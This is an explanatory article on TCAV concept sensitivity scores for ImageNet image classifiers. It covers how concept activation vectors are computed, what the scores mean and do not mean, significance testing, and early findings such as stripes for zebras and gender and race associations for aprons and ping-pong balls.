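# Concept sensitivity scores for ImageNet classifiers: what they show and what they do not

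## ImageNet and concept-based explanation

Concept-based explanation methods describe, in terms a person would use, what a trained neural network responds to. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into classes such as "zebra" or "school bus", a concept is any property that someone can name and show in pictures, such as "striped", "red" or "wheel". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). It scores, for example, how sensitive a classifier's "zebra" output is to stripes. Much of the evidence about TCAV and its successors comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

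### The dataset

The name ImageNet covers both a database and a smaller benchmark drawn from it. The database follows WordNet, which groups English words by meaning, and in August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers picked the benchmark's 1,000 classes, none of them a subcategory of another, for a yearly competition that began in 2010. The list of classes has stayed the same since 2012. "Trained on ImageNet" typically means trained on this 2012 benchmark, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. The benchmark is also called ImageNet-1k.

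The 1,000-class ImageNet dataset contains 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 for each class, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers collected the images from Flickr and other image search engines by searching for the class names in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each image next to a definition of the class and voted on whether the object was there. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. The choice of classes is lopsided, with dog breeds making up 120 of the 1,000, and each image has only one class label even if it shows several things.

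### From picture to class

A classifier receives an image as a grid of pixel colour values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous list, and these numbers are called the layer's activations for that image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used network, produces 2,048 activations at each position of a 7 × 7 grid, or 100,352 in all. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports this count, along with 1,049,600 activations for the last layer of EVA-02-L/14, a more recent network.

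The final step turns activations into one raw score per class, the logit. In ResNet-50 this step is simple: the network averages over the 49 grid positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers, and computes a different weighted sum of them for each of the 1,000 classes. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into probabilities that add up to one:

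$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If two classes have logits of 5 and 3 and the rest are negligible, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. A class's probability can therefore fall while its own logit stays the same, because another class's logit has risen. This matters when comparing methods, since some measure changes in the logit and others measure changes in the probability.

To study a layer $l$, researchers split the network there into two functions. The first, $f_l$, maps an image $x$ to its activations at that layer. The second, $h_{l,k}$, maps those activations to the logit of class $k$, so the logit is $h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$. With a concept method, researchers first look for the concept in $f_l(x)$, then examine how the output of $h_{l,k}$ changes when the activations shift in the concept's direction.

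### Why explanation researchers settled on it

ImageNet classifiers are convenient to study because they are free and ready to use. TCAV needs no retraining, so anyone can apply it to a downloaded classifier. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) took all five of its networks from one public library, with the standard weights. ImageNet's classes also make results easier to judge. Most readers have a view on whether stripes should matter for a zebra, whereas Kim and colleagues needed a medical specialist to judge their results on a network that grades diabetic eye disease. ImageNet also provides, for free, the random pictures that concept methods need for comparison.

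Researchers also use ImageNet out of habit, or to keep their results comparable with earlier work. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, follow the original TCAV setup of ImageNet classes plus concepts from Broden, a collection of pictures with concept labels. *GCAV* (2025), which combines a concept's directions from several layers into one, uses 50 pictures per concept because the original paper did. Schmalwasser and colleagues reran one of the original experiments to show that their faster way of computing concept directions gives much the same answers. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose a smoother version of the score in *α-TCAV*. They start from a network trained on ImageNet, but fit a new final part to it and test it on photographs of birds.

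| Work | Networks trained on ImageNet | Where the concepts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Schmalwasser and colleagues | GoogLeNet, Inception-v3, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-XXL, RegNetY, ViT-B/16, ViT-H/14-CLIP, EVA-G/14, EVA-02-L/14 | Broden, 60 images per concept |
| *GCAV* | ResNet50V2, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2 | Broden, 50 images per concept |
| Wenkmann and Garreau | ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3, ViT-B/16 | Broden textures such as "striped" |
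| Elisha and colleagues | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Base, ViT-Base, ViT-Small | image segments that other AI models find and label |
| Schnoor and colleagues | ResNet-18, with a new final part | labelled attributes of birds |

The models whose names begin with ViT or EVA are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The others are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. GoogLeNet, a design published in 2015, appears in three of the five rows, apparently only because Kim and colleagues used it. Some of the newest work does not use ImageNet. For example, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) applies TCAV to networks that detect skin cancer.

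### Borrowed concepts and missing answers

ImageNet labels a zebra photograph "zebra" but does not record the stripes, the grass or the colour of the sky, so examples of these concepts have to be collected separately. Russakovsky and colleagues considered it infeasible to mark the location of every object in more than a million images, let alone to outline objects or their parts. Kim and colleagues tested two public ImageNet networks on concepts, none of which was among the networks' class labels. They gathered pictures from other datasets, from elsewhere in ImageNet and from a web image search, and 30 search results were enough for some experiments.

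Most later studies have used Broden, which pools four datasets (ADE20K, Pascal, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset) and labels more than 1,190 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours, scenes and textures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, observe that researchers have chosen concept datasets almost entirely by whether they have concept labels. Broden's pictures were not designed to match ImageNet's. A texture picture of "striped" may be a close-up of cloth, while the random picture it is compared with shows a dog on a lawn. A direction that separates the two groups could reflect stripes, or it could partly reflect the difference between close-ups and ordinary photographs.

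Elisha and colleagues use a language model to list attributes for each ImageNet class and a segmentation model to find those attributes in the class's own images. They keep a concept only if it appears in at least 15% of those images, which gave 3,602 concepts. The concept labels therefore depend on two other AI models, and Elisha and colleagues warn that biases in the language model could pass into the explanations.

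The photographs are not a neutral sample of the world either. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) compares ImageNet with a much larger set of web images and formalizes the old suspicion that ImageNet pictures are stereotyped and overly simple views of their class. If this is right, the usual features of a class will tend to appear together, which makes it harder to tell which of them a classifier depends on. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) documents wrong labels, overlapping class definitions and duplicate images. The same group, at CTU Prague, is preparing a complete relabelling of the validation set, *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*. This should improve the class labels, but it will not add labels for concepts such as stripes.

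The most serious weakness is that nobody knows the true reasons behind an ImageNet prediction. The image labels can be used to check predictions, but not explanations. Wenkmann and Garreau give this as their reason for not saying which way of computing a concept direction works best. Judging explanations by common sense is unreliable, because a classifier might recognise zebras by the savannah behind them, and an explanation that named stripes would then look right but be wrong. Several of the decisive tests therefore use other images. For instance, Elisha and colleagues added FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds in which controlled changes to the beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail show how much each part matters to a classifier.

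### Where and what

Before concept methods, the usual way to explain an image classifier was a heat map, also called a saliency map. The simplest kind computes how fast the class's logit would change if each pixel's value changed slightly, and shows the most influential pixels as bright areas. More elaborate versions calculate influence differently, but they all show where in the image it lies.

A heat map shows which part of an image mattered to the network, but not what about that part mattered. Suppose the map for a zebra photograph highlights the animal's flank. The flank has stripes, strong black-and-white contrast, short hair and the outline of a horse, and the map is the same whichever of these the network depends on. Each heat map also covers only one image. Kim and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats, with the ears brighter on one map than on the other, and ask how anyone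 could work out from this how much ears matter for "cat" in general. A person would have to look through many maps and form an impression. Kim and colleagues also cite work in which heat maps from networks with random weights looked similar to those from trained networks.

In a concept explanation, the user picks the property and the method returns a number for it, usually for a whole class at once. The number doesn't include a location, so a high score for "striped" does not show which stripes it reflects, or whether they were on the animal or on a fence behind it. Elisha and colleagues try to provide both the concept and its location with a separate heat map for each concept, so that a picture of a hornbill comes with a map for "yellow beak".

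### Three questions about a yellow bus

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The question of whether the colour yellow had anything to do with that answer could mean at least three things.

One possible question is whether the network encodes yellow. To test this, researchers collect pictures that show a lot of yellow (the concept images) and random pictures (the comparison images), and record the activations of both groups at some layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. If it succeeds on pictures it was not trained on, yellow can be read from that layer's activations. The direction that points from the comparison images towards the concept images is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Success does not show that the network uses yellow to recognize buses, since it may have learned to represent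 yellow because that helps it recognize lemons. If the classifier fails, the layer might still encode yellow in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

Concept sensitivity is the rate at which a class's logit changes when an image's activations move slightly along a concept activation vector (CAV). For a photograph of a school bus, the sensitivity to yellow is positive if the "school bus" logit rises as the activations move along the yellow CAV. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive.

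Most people probably have the third meaning in mind, which is whether the output would change if the bus in the photograph were blue and everything else stayed the same.

Schnoor and colleagues separate the first two questions clearly, and describe the second as whether the network is using the concept for its prediction. "Using" overstates it, because the test considers a tiny push to the network's activations, and no real picture need correspond to the shifted activations. Repainting a bus is a large change. The melanoma study shows how different the second and third questions can be. In the ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 networks it examined, only an average and a weighted sum follow the last layer tested. A push along a given CAV at that layer therefore changes the logit at the same rate for every image, and each run of TCAV returns either 0 or 1. In a ResNet-50 that recognises buses,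 the sensitivity to yellow at that layer would likewise be the same for a yellow bus, a blue bus and an image with no bus.

### Confounding and intervention

The third question is separate because of confounding, a misleading association that arises when a concept occurs together with something else that causes the effect. Pictures of yellow buses also show a row of windows, black lettering and a road. A classifier that depended only on the windows would still give high "school bus" scores to pictures with a lot of yellow, and anyone who only compared scores with colours would conclude that yellow mattered.

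Confounding can also affect the CAV. In the bird data used by Schnoor and colleagues, some attributes are much more common in some species than in others, so a direction from birds without an attribute to birds with it may point partly towards particular species. They therefore computed a second direction, which compares birds with and without the attribute within each species and then averages over the species. For some combinations of attribute and class, the two directions gave considerably different fractions of positive sensitivities. Collecting more pictures makes the estimate of the first direction more precise but does not remove the confounding with species.

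The remedy is an intervention, changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Repainting the bus is an intervention on colour, and the average change in the output over many such pictures is the causal concept effect. Changing only one thing is difficult in practice. Elisha and colleagues intervene by blanking out the part of the image where a concept appears and recording the relative drop in the class's probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 counts as about 0.67. This is fairly reasonable for a yellow beak, but for a yellow bus it would remove most of the bus, and the drop would reflect the missing shape and the odd blank patch as much as the missing colour. ImageNet's photographs came from web searches and do not include the same bus in two colours, so researchers have to make the second picture themselves.

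## Zebras and stripes: how a sensitivity score is computed

Kim and colleagues use zebras and stripes as their running example of how to compute a TCAV score. The calculation measures how the "zebra" logit responds when the network's activations move slightly in a "striped" direction. The photographs themselves are not altered, so no pictures of zebras without stripes are needed. The procedure has five steps: collect pictures, record activations, find the direction, measure each zebra photograph's sensitivity and count the positive sensitivities.

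### Collecting the pictures

The user needs concept images, comparison images and images of the class. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a worked example for a software library that explains neural networks, uses 120 images of striped textures from Broden, several sets of 120 random ImageNet images and 50 ImageNet images of zebras. The random images must not include the striped or zebra images. The network is GoogLeNet, with its standard ImageNet weights.

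The calculation defines "striped" only through the 120 striped pictures. If many of them showed shirts, the concept would be partly about shirts, even if its label were "striped". Kim and colleagues used between 30 and 500 pictures per concept. They left out some of the pictures they had, to imitate a user who cannot collect many.

### Finding the direction

The user runs every striped and random picture through the network up to a chosen layer $l$ and puts that layer's activations for each picture in a list. Each picture is then a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has activations.

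A linear classifier now has to separate the striped points from the random ones. It computes a weighted sum of the activations $a$ and adds a constant:

$$w \cdot a + b$$

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A positive total means "striped" and a negative one means "random". Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the classifier makes few mistakes. The original code uses a linear support vector machine by default, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. This kind of classifier penalizes each point that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

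The boundary is the set of points where the total is zero. In two dimensions it is a line, and in more dimensions it is a flat surface called a hyperplane. The weights $w$ point at right angles to the boundary, towards the striped side. Moving in this direction raises the classifier's total faster than moving the same distance in any other direction. This direction is the CAV. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a CAV of length 1, written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$.

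Suppose a layer had only two activations and training gave the boundary $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 - 1 = 0$. The CAV would be (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1 because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. For a picture with activations (1, 1), the left-hand side of the equation is 0.4, so the picture falls on the striped side. Moving the activations 0.1 along the CAV takes them to (1.06, 1.08) and raises that value to 0.5.

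Real layers are much larger, which makes separation easier. With 240 pictures and some 100,000 activations, a hyperplane can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if both consist of random pictures, so success on the training pictures proves nothing about the network. Kim and colleagues tested their classifiers on separate pictures, a third as many as they had trained on, and found high accuracy at many layers, which is evidence that the network encodes the difference between the two groups. That difference may include more than the concept. When Kim and colleagues generated images to match their CAVs for colours, the images also contained a lot of texture. They did not find this surprising, since a direction in a layer need not correspond to only one concept.

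### Measuring the sensitivity of one photograph

The zebra photographs are first used at this step. Training the CAV involves neither these photographs nor the network's "zebra" output.

As before, $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ turns them into the logit of class $k$. Here $k$ is "zebra" and $C$ is "striped". The concept sensitivity of the image is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \varepsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

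The fraction is the change in the logit after a push of size $\varepsilon$ along the CAV, divided by $\varepsilon$. The limit shrinks the push toward zero, so the result, the sensitivity, is a rate of change known as a directional derivative. Software computes it using the right-hand side, which is the dot product of the gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ and the CAV. The gradient has one entry per activation, and each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation alone increases. Standard neural network software calculates the gradient in a single backward pass.

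The gradient points in the direction in which the "zebra" logit rises fastest, and the CAV points from random pictures towards striped ones. Li explains in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, that the sensitivity is positive if the angle between these two directions is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is greater. The gradient usually differs from one zebra photograph to the next, so the sensitivity for the same CAV can be positive for one photograph and negative for another.

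In an early version of their paper, Kim and colleagues added the whole CAV to an image's activations, called the result a counterfactual image "with more of" the concept, and recorded whether the class's probability rose. They described this as "a bit ad-hoc", since the length of a CAV can depend on how it was trained. The sign of the derivative they later used does not depend on that length. But a derivative describes only the effect of a very small step in the CAV's direction, and a logit that rises at first may fall as the step gets larger.

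The original code, part of which a user copied into the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient of activation arrays*, counts a negative dot product as a positive sensitivity. According to a comment in the code, this is because its gradient points in the direction that decreases the probability of the class. A programmer who copied the rest of the code but missed this reversal would report a score of 0.9 as 0.1. The comment refers to the probability, whereas the formula uses the logit, and the two can move in opposite directions.

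### Counting the signs

The TCAV score is the fraction of the zebra photographs whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

$X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$, and the vertical bars mean the number of images in a set.

The two-activation layer above is enough for a full calculation. Its CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and this table lists the gradients for four zebra photographs.

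| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Sensitivity | Angle to the CAV | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.0 | 27° | yes |
| B | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 | 80° | yes |
| C | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.30 + 0.16 = −0.14 | 105° | no |
| D | (2, 1) | 1.20 + 0.80 = 2.0 | 27° | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph B counts as much as photograph D, although its sensitivity is one-fiftieth as large. Moving 0.1 along the CAV would raise D's logit by about 0.2 and B's by about 0.004.

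A sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative sensitivity, because the formula requires a value greater than zero. If B's gradient were (0.2, −0.15), its sensitivity would be 0.12 − 0.12 = 0 and the score would drop to 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues object to this jump. Their smoother score gives each image a value between 0 and 1 that varies with its sensitivity and equals one half when the sensitivity is zero. With the steepness parameter set to $\alpha = 1$, the four photographs would contribute 0.84, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.98, for an average of 0.69.

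A score can also weight each photograph by the size of its sensitivity. Captum's reference page *Concept-based Interpretability* defines such a magnitude score alongside the usual count. It is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. For the four zebras, this gives 3.04 / 3.18, or about 0.96.

### What a score of 0.75 means

A score of 0.75 means that for three quarters of the zebra photographs tested, a small enough push along this CAV, at this layer, raises the "zebra" logit. Li reads a score of 0.8 as saying that the concept positively influences 80% of the "zebra" predictions. This is close, and it correctly treats the score as a percentage of images, but "influences" suggests that stripes in the photographs contributed to the predictions. The calculation includes no check for stripes, and it would also produce a sensitivity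 for a photograph of a plain brown horse.

The score is the fraction of photographs with a positive sensitivity, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is. If all four photographs in the example had a sensitivity of 0.01, the score would rise to 1, even though moving along the CAV would hardly change the logit. In Captum's worked example, which uses a layer of GoogLeNet called inception4d, all 50 zebra photographs had a positive sensitivity to "striped" with either of two sets of random pictures, so the score was 1.0 both times. Captum also reported a magnitude, which was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other. These magnitudes are only a rough guide, because Captum's example uses an average of several gradients (a method called integrated gradients) instead of the plain gradient, and the CAVs may differ in length.

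The clearest case is the kind of last layer mentioned in the previous section, where every image has the same sensitivity and each run scores either 0 or 1. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove this for any layer that only a weighted sum follows. The logit is then $w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where $w_k$ holds the class's weights and $b_k$ is a constant. Its gradient is always $w_k$, so the sensitivity is

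$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = w_k \cdot v_C^l$$

The score is 1 whether this product is 0.001 or 10. Aslam and colleagues use the result to save time by skipping the photographs of the class. Extreme scores are common in practice. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, 95.8% of the TCAV scores computed with Captum were exactly 0 or 1. A reader who read these scores as measures of strength would conclude that nearly every concept was either all-important or irrelevant to the skin-cancer classifiers.

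Scores for different concepts can add up to more than 1, so the score for stripes is not the share of a prediction that is due to stripes. For example, "striped", "black and white" and "grassy" could each score 0.9 for zebras. The score can also be low even if stripes are essential. Suppose the "zebra" logit rises with the amount of stripe up to some level and is flat beyond it. For a zebra with stripes well beyond that level, a small push toward "striped" doesn't change the logit. Its sensitivity is therefore zero, which lowers the score, although removing the stripes altogether would lower the logit.

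The neutral score is 0.5, because a push along the CAV of a concept unrelated to a class should raise the class's logit about as often as it lowers it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) computed scores for the concept "dog" and all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50. The dog breeds had clearly positive scores, and most of the other classes were near 0.5. A score near 0 means that the push lowers the logit, or leaves it unchanged, in nearly every image, so it is not a sign that the concept is irrelevant.

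### Stripes against dots and zigzags

The comparison images can show other concepts instead of being random. For a relative CAV, the user trains the classifier to tell one concept from another, such as striped textures from dotted ones. With three textures, the comparison images for "striped" are the dotted and zigzagged images together, and the CAVs for the other two textures are trained the same way.

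Training a CAV for stripes against other textures from the same collection removes the difference between close-ups and ordinary photographs, which can distort a CAV trained against random pictures. The CAV then has to reflect what sets stripes apart from the other textures.

The choice of comparison images affects the CAV. Kim and colleagues ranked photographs of corgis by how closely their activations matched a "striped" CAV trained against other textures. The best matches contained a striped tube or vertical blinds, so the CAV did detect stripes in ordinary photographs. The worst matches showed checkered or knitted patterns rather than simply lacking stripes. Kim and colleagues suspect this was because the comparison images included such patterns.

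For this reason, a relative score answers a different question. The arithmetic is easiest to see if the CAV is simply the difference between the average activations of the two groups of pictures, which is one of several alternatives to training a classifier. With averages $m_s$ for striped, $m_d$ for dotted and $m_r$ for random pictures,

$$m_s - m_d = (m_s - m_r) - (m_d - m_r)$$

The sensitivity to "striped rather than dotted" is the sensitivity to "striped" minus the sensitivity to "dotted", as long as the directions are not rescaled. It is positive if stripes raise the "zebra" logit more than dots do, but also if both lower it and dots lower it more. For example, sensitivities of −0.1 for stripes and −0.5 for dots give a relative sensitivity of +0.4. A high relative score therefore means that moving away from dots and towards stripes favours "zebra", but stripes themselves may not favour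 it.

Captum's example also runs the three-way comparison, and "striped" scores far above "zigzagged" and "dotted" for zebras at all three layers tested. This is evidence that the network's zebra prediction is more sensitive to stripes than to the other two textures, but that could be true even if the network recognises most zebras by their outline. The tutorial therefore overstates the result when it concludes that "striped" is an essential concept in predicting "zebra".

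When only two groups of pictures are compared, the score of one determines the score of the other. Reversing the CAV reverses the sign of every sensitivity, so when "striped" scored 0.98 against random pictures in Captum's example, "random" scored 0.02. The 0.02 contains the same information as the 0.98, so it is not evidence about random pictures.

### Five hundred runs and a spurious dot

A single high score may be due to the particular random pictures used. In their early version, Kim and colleagues tested zebras against textures that should be unrelated, including "honeycombed", "bumpy" and "lace-like", and "lace-like" scored high. Lace does look vaguely like stripes, but the score was often fairly high even when they drew both groups of pictures at random, so that the CAV represented no concept.

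Zebra photographs tend to have similar gradients, so moving along a meaningless CAV raises the logit for most of them or lowers it for most of them, depending on whether the CAV happens to lean towards or away from those gradients. The scores of meaningless CAVs therefore average around 0.5 over many draws, but any one score can be far from 0.5. In the kind of last layer that Aslam and colleagues describe, every meaningless CAV scores either 0 or 1.

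Even a CAV for a real concept changes when the random pictures change. Suppose a new set of random pictures rotated the CAV in the toy example by 14 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.38, 0.92). The sensitivities of photographs A and D would still be clearly positive, at 0.85 and 1.69, and C's would remain just below zero. But B's would fall from 0.04 to −0.02, which would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.5.

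As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times. Each run uses the same striped pictures and a fresh set of random ones, and produces its own CAV and its own score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Its test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average of the $n$ scores and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. The further $t$ is from zero in either direction, the less plausible it is that the true average is 0.5. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of hypotheses tested. With three concepts and the usual threshold of 0.05, each concept would have to pass at about 0.017.

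At a layer called mixed4a, a CAV for "dotted" gave a high score for zebras, which would have been hard to explain. The result failed the test over repeated runs, and Kim and colleagues discarded it as spurious. However, a score can pass the test while being barely above neutral. If 500 runs averaged 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2, $t$ would be about 5.6, which is very strong evidence that the true mean is not 0.5. Later work has found other reasons for caution, including how the test treats repeated runs.

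Few users follow the original procedure exactly. Some, like Kim and colleagues at first, compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. Most do far fewer runs, and the sample command in Kim and colleagues' code repository specifies only two.

| Procedure | CAVs per concept | Test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, early version | 50 to 100 | z-test | scores of random CAVs |
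| Kim and colleagues, published version | typically 500 | two-sided t-test | 0.5 |
| Li | at least 10 | two-sided t-test | scores of random CAVs |
| Aslam and colleagues | 30 | two-sided t-test | not stated |
| Captum's worked example | 4 | t-test | the mirror-image scores of the same CAVs |

In Captum's comparison of "striped" with random concepts, each "random" score is 1 minus the "striped" score from the same run. The average gap between the two is therefore zero exactly when the "striped" scores average 0.5, so the comparison tests the "striped" scores from four runs against 0.5, not against separate scores for random concepts.

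Li reports an example from the code repository that used 10 random sets, 50 pictures per set and no Bonferroni correction. In an Inception network trained on ImageNet, "dotted" failed the test for zebras, as one would hope, while "striped" and "zigzagged" both passed. Li takes this to mean that both concepts help the model identify zebras. But the "zigzagged" CAV could equally point partly towards stripes, since a zigzag is made of slanted parallel lines, and the test cannot show which explanation is correct.

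## Fire engines, dumbbells and aprons: first findings on ImageNet classifiers

The first TCAV results for ImageNet classifiers came from two Google networks, GoogLeNet and its successor Inception V3. Kim and colleagues report high scores for red in fire engines, Siberian huskies in dogsleds, arms in dumbbells, "female" in aprons and a race concept in ping-pong balls. All these scores are relative. For example, the CAV for red separates red pictures from green, blue and yellow ones, so a high score does not necessarily mean that red itself raises the "fire engine" logit.

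The scores cover every layer tested in GoogLeNet but only the last three in Inception V3, so any conclusion about early layers comes from GoogLeNet alone. An early version of the paper includes more results for GoogLeNet, obtained by the cruder method of adding the whole CAV and checking whether the class's probability rose.

### Red engines and sled dogs

Kim and colleagues present these three results as confirming common sense, since most fire engines are red, huskies pull sleds and zebras have stripes. The early version of their paper also includes yellow for cabs and bumpy textures for cucumbers.

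The high score for red agrees with common sense, but this is fairly weak evidence for TCAV, since red and fire engines occur together in photographs. A high score for green would have counted against the method.

The colour results leave less room for a rival explanation than results for concepts collected from photographs. In the early version, Kim and colleagues made the colour pictures by filling the colour channels with random values. The red pictures therefore contain no ladders, wheels or city streets that could have influenced the red CAV.

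The husky result has no such protection. Snow is common in photographs of both huskies and dogsleds. If the comparison pictures showed less snow, the "husky" CAV would point partly towards snow, and the score could be high even if the dogs had no effect on the network's output. Comparing huskies in snow with other things in snow would help show whether the dogs contribute to the score.

### Aprons, bikinis and red cucumbers

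Other results seemed to reflect the content of the training photographs. In the early version, the concepts "women" and "model women" both scored high for the class "bikini". Kim and colleagues then realized that most of the bikini pictures show professional models, who are not typical of people who wear bikinis. The concept "baby" scored high for school buses, and some of the school bus pictures include young children riding in the bus or standing in front of it.

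The strangest result was that red scored high for cucumbers. Kim and colleagues believe this is because some cucumber pictures also contain red vegetables such as tomatoes. That is plausible, but the early method measured the probability of "cucumber" rather than its logit. A push towards red may have lowered the logits of other green things, such as zucchini, which would raise the probability of "cucumber" even if its own logit did not change. The first explanation would mean that the network has learned an odd association between cucumbers and red, while the second requires only that it associates zucchini with green.

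The apron result appears in the published version. Kim and colleagues suspected that the networks were sensitive to gender and race, although nobody had trained them on these categories, and they count the high score for "female" in aprons as confirmation. There are at least three ways to get such a score:

- The network may respond to women's faces or bodies, because women wear most of the aprons in the training photographs.
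- The "female" pictures may show more kitchens and other indoor scenes than the comparison pictures, in which case the CAV points partly towards kitchens.
- The "female" pictures may show more dresses, shoulder straps or patterned cloth, which look rather like aprons.

Only the first is what most readers would call a gender bias. The second and third could arise from the choice of concept images, even if the network does not depend unusually on gender. The problem is worse for "model women" and bikinis, since photographs of models may well include swimwear. Photographs of men and women in the same rooms and clothes would distinguish between these explanations, but they would be tedious to collect.

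Showing that a classifier is biased also doesn't show that its dataset is biased. TCAV measures the network, so someone still has to look at the training photographs. Kim and colleagues looked at the pictures of bikinis, school buses and cucumbers, but they report what they saw in terms like "most", "some" and "a number of" and give no counts.

### Dumbbells and ping-pong balls

Two of the results match what other researchers had already noticed by eye. In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka generated images from GoogLeNet-type networks with DeepDream, a technique that starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a chosen output. The dumbbells they generated had an arm attached. Kim and colleagues found that "arms" scored higher for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they compared it with. ImageNet had no label for arms, so they collected the pictures themselves, using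 only 30 for each concept.

The agreement between DeepDream and TCAV is encouraging but not surprising, because both methods follow the gradient of the network's output for "dumbbell". DeepDream follows it back to the pixels, while TCAV stops at a chosen layer. Neither method tests whether the network would fail to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor. With 30 pictures per concept, the "arms" concept may also include bare skin, hands or gym equipment.

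The ping-pong result goes back to *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017), whose main example was the basketball class in ResNet-101. Stock and Cisse altered test photographs in tiny steps designed to change the network's answer. Photographs still classified as "basketball" after ten steps served as prototypes, the network's most typical examples of the class. Those whose classification changed after a single step served as criticisms, examples that fit the class badly. They then counted who appeared in the photographs.

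| Photographs of basketball | At least one black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | about 55% |
| Prototypes | about 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

The prototypes were unbalanced even though the training photographs were nearly balanced. Stock and Cisse suggest comparing how often black people appear in basketball photographs with how often they appear in the other classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that black people appeared in 5% of all other photographs and white people in 40%. A black person would then be over ten times as common in basketball photographs as elsewhere, and a white person only 1.4 times as common. A network could learn to associate black people with basketball from this difference, even though the basketball class is balanced. Counting people only in the apron photographs would therefore not settle the apron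 question either.

Stock and Cisse also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was the person's skin colour. In each pair, the network labelled the photograph of the black person "basketball" and gave the other photograph a different label. This comparison is closer to an intervention than a TCAV score is, although two different photographs never differ in only one respect.

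The earlier study makes only one remark about ping-pong balls, without figures, which is that the network very often gives this label to pictures of "Asians dressed in red". Kim and colleagues compared four concepts, Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian, and describe their result as quantitative confirmation. It does extend the finding to other networks. However, the original remark leaves open whether the network was responding to ethnicity or to red clothing, and comparing race concepts does not settle that. If the concept pictures for one group happened to include more red shirts or more sports halls, the score would be ambiguous in the same way. If they showed only faces, the score would be better evidence about ethnicity but would no longer confirm quite the same observation. A score for red in the ping-pong class would have been an easy extra check.

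### Early stripes, late race

In GoogLeNet, stripes affected the "zebra" score in earlier layers, while the race concept gave a stronger signal for "ping-pong ball" in layers closer to the output. This fits the common view that early layers respond to textures and later ones to people and objects. Kim and colleagues take scores near the output to reflect a more direct influence on the prediction.

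GoogLeNet's final steps could explain at least part of the rise. Like the ResNet-50 in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, it ends with an average and a weighted sum. At the last layer before these steps, all photographs in a run therefore share the same sensitivity, and the run scores either 0 or 1. If a concept has a weak but consistent positive effect, perhaps 60% of the photographs have a positive sensitivity in a middle layer. If the shared sensitivity at the last layer is slightly positive in nearly every run, the average score there is close to 1, even if the effect is no stronger. This is a reason to treat high scores for Inception V3 with some care, since only its last three layers were considered.

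### The colour and stripe results again

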